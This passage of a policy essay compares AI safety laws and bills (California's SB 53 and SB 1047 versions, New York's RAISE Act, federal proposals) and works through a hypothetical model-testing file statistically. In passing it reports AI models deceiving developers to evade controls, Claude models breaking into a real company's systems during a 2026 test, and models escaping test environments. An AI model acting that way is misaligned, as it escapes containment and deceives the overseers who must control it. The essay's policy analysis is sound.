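These duties don't set a level that tests have to reach. The word "adequacy" appears only in reference to the company's own review of its mitigations. A company that describes a weak test honestly, runs it and publishes the result has complied. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

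In SB 53, the language of care remains only in the findings. The Legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care," in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A lawyer could cite that sentence when arguing about the law's purpose, but the state cannot penalize anyone for falling short of it. The law also does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

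### Incidents and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model, or theft or alteration of its weights, that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

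The list leaves out many near misses. If a model breaks into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test, as Claude models did in 2026, these definitions don't require the developer to report it unless someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materializes or the model deceives its developer. Such an incident is useful evidence about how well companies contain models during testing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or does not follow its own framework. If a company skipped $3 million of tests promised in its framework and a court treated that as one violation, the company would still save $2 million after paying the maximum fine, though the embarrassment might hurt it more than the fine.

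Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. SB 1047's August text partly offset that incentive by also counting the quality of a company's protocol, but SB 53 penalizes companies only for failing to follow their own frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework, such as by lowering its testing standards, must still publish a justification within 30 days.

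A court could examine a developer's tests most closely under the rule on false statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances." Suppose a company announces that its tests showed its model cannot help with biological weapons, although its own scientists had warned that the tests could not show this. If the announcement proves misleading, good faith alone will not protect the company, because the statement must also have been reasonable. But a company can avoid that question by publishing its test scores without saying what they prove.

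One definition also moved back towards an earlier version of SB 1047, which simply tested whether information was publicly accessible. In August 2024, Wiener replaced that test with one based on what an ordinary person could reasonably find. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The words "substantially similar form" may preserve part of Wiener's change, since scattered virology papers differ greatly from a finished set of instructions.

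### How the bill shrank, and why Anthropic backed it

SB 53 originally required more. In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the concessions made to opponents. The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, and the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general could no longer use regulations to change which developers the bill covered, and the state's Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year. Dropping the audits mattered most for testing, since nobody outside the company now has to check that it ran the tests it promised.

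Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*. The company said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. It preferred SB 53's reliance on disclosure to SB 1047's technical requirements, which it considered too prescriptive. It also said that leading developers already did much of what the bill required, but that competition might lead them to do less if the law didn't require it.

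SB 53 largely follows the disclosure plan that Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter about SB 1047. It omits the letter's other half, which would have made a company share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices. SB 53 leaves existing law in place, so injured people can still sue for negligence and use a published framework as evidence, though it is difficult to prove that a company had a duty to guard against other people's crimes.

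Anthropic also suggested that the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations.

### New York passes a ban and then removes it

New York's legislature was willing to go further than California's. In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom's veto, it passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Developers also had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk," describe their testing procedure in detail, and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests.

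New York's bill used neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care." SB 1047's final text had required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate a model's risk, while New York required "the testing procedure to evaluate" it. New York's bill set its standard mainly through its release ban, which, like SB 1047's, gave no number for an unreasonable risk.

The RAISE Act's penalties were tougher than those in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without showing harm or an imminent threat. Wiener had dropped a similar power from SB 1047 in August 2024.

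The act did borrow from negligence law in its definition of harm. When another person misused a model, the harm counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it.
2. The misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

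A developer that had taken every sensible precaution against a terrorist would therefore have had a good defense, even though the ban itself did not mention care.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a complete rewrite. Legislators first rejected it, then negotiated a somewhat stronger version that still followed California's language closely.

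Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article omits the ban on releasing a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk, and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated.

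| | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule | No rule |
| Description of testing | Procedure "in detail" | How the company "handles" thresholds and assessments, "in detail" | How the company "approaches" them |
| Test results | Records that let others repeat the tests | Published summary | Published summary |
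| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

Hochul had a point about specificity, because companies could not have known from the original act how much testing would show that a risk was reasonable. This was also the best objection to SB 1047. But the amendments removed the standard instead of adding the missing detail. That left companies with clearer duties and no requirement for how good their tests must be.

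The amendments also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The bill as passed covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A break-in during a cybersecurity test might have qualified. The amended act uses nearly the same list of incidents as California's SB 53.

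The amendments went further than California's law in one respect, by creating a regulator with general power to write rules. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can require companies to report or publish more information, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before operating in the state. The office could require much fuller accounts of tests. It is less clear that it could tell a company its tests were too weak, because the act authorizes rules to carry out its provisions, and those provisions set no minimum standard for tests.

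On 15 May 2026, the act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, tried to fill that gap with a bill also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk." The bill would revive the idea of unreasonable risk, but an agency would turn it into rules that companies could read in advance. This answers Hochul's complaint better than deleting the standard. A separate Gounardes bill on the New York State Senate's website concerns outside verifiers, who would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. Like SB 53's penalties, these checks would not address the quality of the framework itself.

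Neither California's law nor New York's amended act imposes a duty of "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care" on developers. New York copied California's finding about "due care" almost word for word.

### The federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in who would judge a company's tests before the government blocked a model.

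The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private auditors. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization" among the draft's defined terms. The first term is close to SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" because someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

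*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as a bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and ongoing assessments. Transformer reports that Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

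Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued that legislators cannot write perfect rules for a technology that is so hard to measure. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes." Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress can amend a law. But if developers choose and pay them, competition can also reward the most lenient verifier. Financial auditing has the same problem, but AI verifiers would lack the detailed rules that limit it there.

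Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would change the effect of an inconclusive test more than any choice between "assurance" and "care." Under every version of SB 1047, a developer could release its model unless the state went to court and won, so an inconclusive test usually left the developer free to release. Under an approval rule like the one for nuclear reactors, the developer can't release the model until its evidence satisfies the regulator. The rule's strictness would still depend on how much evidence the regulator requires.

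The outline of the SAFE AI Act, announced on 19 November, combines safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

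Maloy's phrase combines the two ideas that distinguished SB 1047's versions. A company has to show that it did the work, which careful testing might satisfy even if the result is inconclusive. The emergency power would require more than doubt, because Jacobs described it as applying when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger."

Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If developers were liable no matter how careful they had been, they would have to pay for harm from dangers their tests missed. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

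A fourth effort comes closest to the standard that Wiener chose in August 2024. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

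| Proposal | Who would judge | When | Standard, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, with a federal regulator able to block dangerous models | Through audits and continuing assessments | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Before release | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies and other outside reviewers | Before wide use, and in emergencies | "Serious and immediate danger" for the emergency power |
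| Senate talks | The government, subject to review by a federal court | Before release | A duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models |

The proposals also differ on state laws. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state rules. The three main proposals, as they stood in December, would leave stronger state laws in place, so California and New York could still add their own testing standard.

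### Can anyone do the judging?

OpenAI has proposed a federal plan that would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement would have real force only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper also questions building a private industry of assessors from scratch when there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testing might be faster and more independent.

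The amount of testing looks manageable. If five laboratories each release four models a year, and each model needs ten weeks of testing (the upper end of the estimate METR's policy director gave California legislators in 2024), the total is 200 weeks of testing a year. That would keep about four teams working continuously. Recruiting those teams would be hard, but they would cost little compared with training the models.

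Interpreting the results is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI know their own models better than any agency does, yet both have released models without knowing whether those models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. A regulator with the same evidence would be just as uncertain. It could refuse approval, which might block the most capable models for months, or it could do as the companies did and accept strong safeguards in place of proof that a capability is absent. If a law requires approval but does not say what to do when tests are inconclusive, it leaves that choice to the agency.

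### A retreat in law, but not in proposals

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish and implement safety frameworks. In the laws that governors have signed, lawmakers reached that consensus by giving up on judging whether tests are good enough. After SB 1047 moved to reasonable care, SB 53 set no standard for tests, and New York's amendments removed a release ban that both houses had passed.

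The retreat was not steady, though. New York's legislators passed that ban after California's veto, with early fines that Wiener had already given up. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal testing program. Its text on Congress.wiki includes a plan to use the program's results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements. The more demanding proposals of 2026 therefore had predecessors, even from the period when disclosure requirements were prevailing.

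The 2026 proposals also go further than the first version of SB 1047, from early 2024, which set a demanding standard but left each developer to decide whether its own model met it. Schiff's bill would give that decision to a regulator, and the SAFE AI Act would let evaluators watch the tests. Both would address the weakness of self-assessment, which the change from "assurance" to "care" did not fix. Their prospects are uncertain, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer in December.

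## The same test results judged under four texts

The differences between SB 53 and the versions of SB 1047 are easiest to see in a single case. The company, its model and its test results are imaginary.

The company trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost $200 million, its only large expense apart from staff. It earns more than $500 million a year, so SB 53's main duties would apply to it. It runs the model on its own computers and does not publish the weights. Before release, it wants to know whether the model could help somebody break into a water utility's network and do $500 million of damage. Its file contains three things:

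- **Misuse attempts.** Staff retrained a copy of the model so that it would not refuse, then had it try 3,000 separate times to take over a simulated utility network. They stopped each attempt after an hour. None succeeded.
- **A human study.** Twenty people with basic computing skills tried an easier break-in, ten with the model's help and ten without. Four of the first group succeeded and two of the second.
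- **An unchecked weakness.** Two months before the release, a rival with a comparable model published a finding that a one-hour limit hides what models can do. When the rival allowed ten hours, its own model's success rate rose from zero to 2%. The company never checked whether its test had the same fault.

Before training, the company had decided that the model would pass if none of the misuse attempts succeeded and the gain in the human study was less than 25 percentage points. The model met both conditions.

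### What 3,000 failures can show

Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 of 100 such test series would have included a success.

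A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 successes in a million similar attempts. The true rate might also be zero, since the test results are consistent with either. To bring the bound down to one success in a million, the company would need 3 million failures in a row. At $50 an attempt, that would cost $150 million, three-quarters of what it cost to train the model.

The 0.1% bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that the scoring catches every success. If staff had written only 30 different prompts and run each 100 times with nearly identical results, the file would hold closer to 30 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 10%. If the scoring misses half of the successes, the bound doubles.

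The most important assumption is that the attempts resemble what real attackers would do. Suppose one attacker in 100 uses a trick the testers never thought of, and it works 20% of the time. That alone gives an overall success rate of 0.2%, twice the bound. The rival's finding is a more serious problem because every attacker can wait. If the 2% rate applied to this model too, a million ten-hour attempts would produce about 20,000 successes, and no number of failed one-hour attempts would have revealed it.

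The human study adds little because it had only ten people in each group. The gain was 20 points, but the 95% range runs roughly from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 59. The company compared its pass mark only with the 20-point estimate. Narrowing the range to about 10 points either way would take around 150 people in each group.

### What a careful company would spend

The company could repeat the attempts with a ten-hour limit, run the human study with 300 people, and repair whatever these tests found. Suppose all of this costs $5 million. Under the Hand formula, the negligence test that weighs a precaution's cost against the harm it prevents, the company should spend the money if

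$5 million < (reduction in the probability of harm) × $500 million

The extra work costs as much as the expected harm it prevents when it lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point. If the model has a 1% chance of causing the harm and the work would prevent it half the time, the reduction is 0.5 points. That is worth $2.5 million, less than the work costs, so the company may skip it. If the chance is 4%, the reduction is 2 points, worth $10 million, and skipping the work is careless.

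The file doesn't show whether the chance of harm is 1% or 4%. The 0.1% bound applies to one attempt in a simulation. To calculate the probability of harm from it, the company also needs to know how many people will seriously try and how often a successful break-in does $500 million of damage. Suppose ten attackers a year make one attempt each, and one break-in in ten is that costly. At a success rate of 0.1%, the yearly chance of the harm is about 0.1%, and removing it is worth only $500,000. At the rival's 2%, the chance is about 2%, and removing it is worth $10 million. The verdict changes even though the assumptions about attackers and damage are the same. If the harm were $50 billion, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would justify the $5 million.

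One part of the work, a pilot of 100 ten-hour attempts, is much easier to justify. At $500 per attempt, it would cost $50,000 and would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $500 million harm by one in 10,000. If the model had the rival's 2% success rate, the pilot would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

### Under the February text

Under the February 2024 text, the test was whether the company could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. The company could not do so on this file, because a 20-point gain is already close to its own 25-point limit and the true gain could be much larger. The file also lacks the fine-tuning by outside experts that the protocol's tests had to include.

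The company would therefore have had to run the ten-hour attempts, bring in the outside experts and probably conduct a larger human study before it could make a positive safety determination. It could still have released the model without that determination if it had reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

If the company made the determination anyway, the law would have treated the weakness as foreseeable, because a comparable developer had found it before the release. But the determination would have been unreasonable on this ground only if ignoring the weakness led to a wrong answer. If the model also failed when given ten hours, the company would have escaped this rule by luck, since it had no more evidence than a company whose model succeeded.

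The company would have judged the file first. After the release, it would have had to send its methods and results to the Frontier Model Division, where an expert might have noticed the one-hour limit. Under the State of California's February text, an attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that a company was violating the law had little discretion, because the text used "shall commence a civil action" where later versions used "may." A court could then have imposed a penalty of up to $20 million before anybody was hurt.

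If an attack followed, the people harmed could have received damages, and the court could have ordered the company to delete the model. February's text also required companies that released a model without a determination to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that its actions could be traced to the model and the user responsible. The June and August versions kept a similar duty. This duty matters because a utility that cannot tell which model an attacker used can sue only the attacker.

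### Under the June text

From 20 June, the company's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The 0.1% bound alone would not have ruled out such assurance, because assurance did not mean certainty. The company could also have pointed out that its testers had removed the refusals that real attackers would face.

But the state would have had the better argument. The file contains no test of the company's filters or other safeguards, yet the company would have been asking a court to trust them. It would also have been relying on a human study whose results were compatible with a gain of 59 points, and on a hacking test with a published flaw.

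The Assembly committee's June text dropped February's rule on weaknesses that rivals had found. But it required a yearly review of the protocol to account for industry best practices, so the company might eventually have adopted the ten-hour limit in its tests, perhaps after the release. To have reasonable assurance at release, the company would have had to repeat the attempts with the longer limit or show that its safeguards would stop attackers who had ten hours. It would also have needed a larger human study, unless the evidence about safeguards was strong enough to cover the worst of that range.

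The company again made the first decision. An officer who certified compliance in the honest belief that the tests were good enough would have had a defense to perjury, but that belief would not have protected the company from a civil penalty.

The state might have learned about the ignored paper from an employee. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the July version let employees report an unreasonable risk from any AI model, including models too small to be covered. An engineer who had read the rival's paper could have taken it to the attorney general, who could have sought up to $20 million without waiting for an attack. After an attack, the attorney general could also have sought damages and an order to shut down or delete the model.

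### Under the August text

Under the August text, the company's testing procedure had to take reasonable care to evaluate the risk. Much of the file supports the company on this point. The staff removed the refusals, made 3,000 attempts, and studied human users as well as the model alone. A court might have accepted a small human study as a sensible first step.

Ignoring the rival's paper is much harder to defend than skipping the $50,000 pilot, because the paper cost almost nothing to read. The Legislature's enrolled text also required developers to "consider industry best practices," whereas the equivalent clause in the committee's June text mentioned only official guidance. One rival's discovery may not amount to an industry practice, but a company that read the paper and gave a good reason for rejecting it would have been in a far better position than one that did not read it.

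Suppose the company had run the pilot and all 100 attempts had failed. It could probably have stopped there and met the duty of care. But by the rule of three, 100 straight failures put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3%, higher than the rate the rival reported. The company would still have had to explain its confidence under the June text, whereas under the August text it could have answered that a careful company would not have spent millions more, given the evidence it had.

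An auditor would have reviewed the file each year, and a court could have ordered the company to run a missing test if skipping it threatened irreparable harm. The state could not have fined the company for the skipped check alone unless it created an imminent risk. The enrolled text also required an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns. The company had to share these reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who were not implicated in them. If the engineer had used that channel, the company's leaders could not easily have claimed later that they didn't know about the paper.

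After an attack, the attorney general could have sought the $20 million penalty, but would have had to show that the violation caused the harm. If the attacker had left the model working for ten hours, the link between the skipped check and the harm would have been strong. If the attacker had bought a stolen password and used the model only to write a ransom note, better testing would not have prevented the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a related question judges often ask, whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. In Calvin's example, the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, so the original developer would not have been responsible for the harm.

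The enrolled text made two other changes to the company's legal exposure. It allowed punitive damages, which California reserves for oppression, fraud or malice. Overlooking a paper would not qualify, but ordering staff not to run the pilot for fear of the results would come closer. The text also voided any contract terms that shifted the company's liability to users.

### Under SB 53

SB 53 requires the company to publish its approach to testing and follow it. The company complies if its framework described the two tests and their pass marks, and it ran the tests and published an honest summary. The law requires no further test unless the company promised one. The company would also have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and in this case none were.

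The $500 million harm in the example is also only half of SB 53's property damage threshold for a catastrophe. The company would have to cover this kind of attack in its framework only because a worse one might reach the threshold. A fall in the utility's share price would not count toward it, because lost equity value is not property damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis.

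The company decides whether its tests are good enough, and nobody outside it reviews that decision before release. An engineer could still report the rival's paper to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company could not lawfully retaliate, under the protections described in a California Legislature analysis of the bill. But the attorney general would have no violation to pursue unless the company had broken a promise or misled the public. Publishing the test scores alone would not be misleading, though announcing that the model cannot break into a utility could be.

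If the $500 million attack happened and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report it as a critical safety incident. If the damage were large enough to require a report, the public might not see the report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest. The utility could still sue for negligence, but if its losses were purely financial, it might struggle to show that the company owed it a duty of care.

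| | February 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the file | No positive safety determination; release possible with safeguards | Probably not enough for assurance | Careless about the published weakness; otherwise arguable | Complies |
| Further testing owed | Ten-hour attempts, outside experts, probably a larger human study | Ten-hour attempts and a larger human study, or strong evidence about safeguards | A pilot of ten-hour attempts, and more if it finds a problem | None, unless promised |
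| Who judges before release | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Who can judge later | Attorney general and court | Attorney general and court | Yearly auditor, attorney general and court | Attorney general and court, on promises and honesty only |
| Sanction before harm | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million | Court order; no fine without imminent risk | Up to $1 million per broken promise or false statement |
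| After harm | Penalty, damages, possible deletion | Penalty, damages, possible deletion | Penalty if the violation caused the harm; damages | Ordinary negligence suit |

### If the company had tested better

Suppose the company spends the $5 million before releasing the model. It brings in outside experts to fine-tune the model, makes 3,000 new attempts with a ten-hour limit, and runs the human study with 300 people.

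In one outcome, every attempt fails again. The human study finds a gain of 3 points, with a range from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 12. All four texts would probably accept this file. The new attempts have not lowered the statistical bound on the success rate, which is still 0.1%. But the bound now applies to a patient attacker with expert help, which makes it far better evidence about real use. A strict reader of the February text could still object that the results don't rule out 1,000 successes in a million attempts, and the bill gave no number that would settle the objection.

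In the other outcome, the model succeeds 60 times in 3,000, a rate of 2%. The February text would have denied the company its determination, and all three versions of SB 1047 would have required safeguards and prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable care matters little here, because a company taking reasonable care has to act on a danger it knows about. Under SB 53, the company must instead publish a summary of the result and do whatever it promised in its framework, which might mean withholding the model or only holding a meeting about it.

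Knowing the danger can even give the company a stronger case. Suppose new tests show that its filters stop 99 of every 100 such attacks. The success rate falls from 2% to 0.02%, or about 200 successes in a million attempts. That is a fifth of the lowest rate that the original file, with no successes, could rule out. The calculation assumes that the filters stop skilled attackers as often as clumsy ones, so the company would have to test them against skilled attackers. If the filters stopped 300 skilled attacks in a row, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1% on the share that get through.

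### If the rivals had tested less

The next case uses the original file, but three other companies with comparable models make only 300 one-hour attempts each and study no human users. Their upper bound is 1%, ten times weaker than the one in the file. The fourth rival has still published its finding, and these three companies have also ignored it.

This would not have helped the company under the February text, when one rival's discovery was enough, and would have helped only a little under the June text. Evidence does not become more convincing because other companies have less of it, although the draft jury instructions would have let jurors compare protocols.

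Under the August text, the comparison would have been one of the four factors for judging care. The company could have argued that its protocol was better than three of the other four. That argument is strong against the complaint that it should have spent $5 million more, but weaker against the complaint about the $50,000 pilot, because a court could find most of the industry careless, as Judge Hand did with the tug owners. Under SB 53, the rivals' tests don't affect whether the company complied.

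The standards differ more if the fourth rival never discovers the weakness. The company would then have no warning to ignore, so it would have a good claim to have taken reasonable care, and February's rule on known weaknesses would not apply. The human study would still be compatible with a gain of 59 points. Under the February text, the company could not have treated that result as ruling out the danger. Under the June text, it would have needed a larger study or good evidence about its safeguards. Under the August text, it could have replied that none of its rivals had studied human users, and it would probably have been allowed to stop at twenty people.
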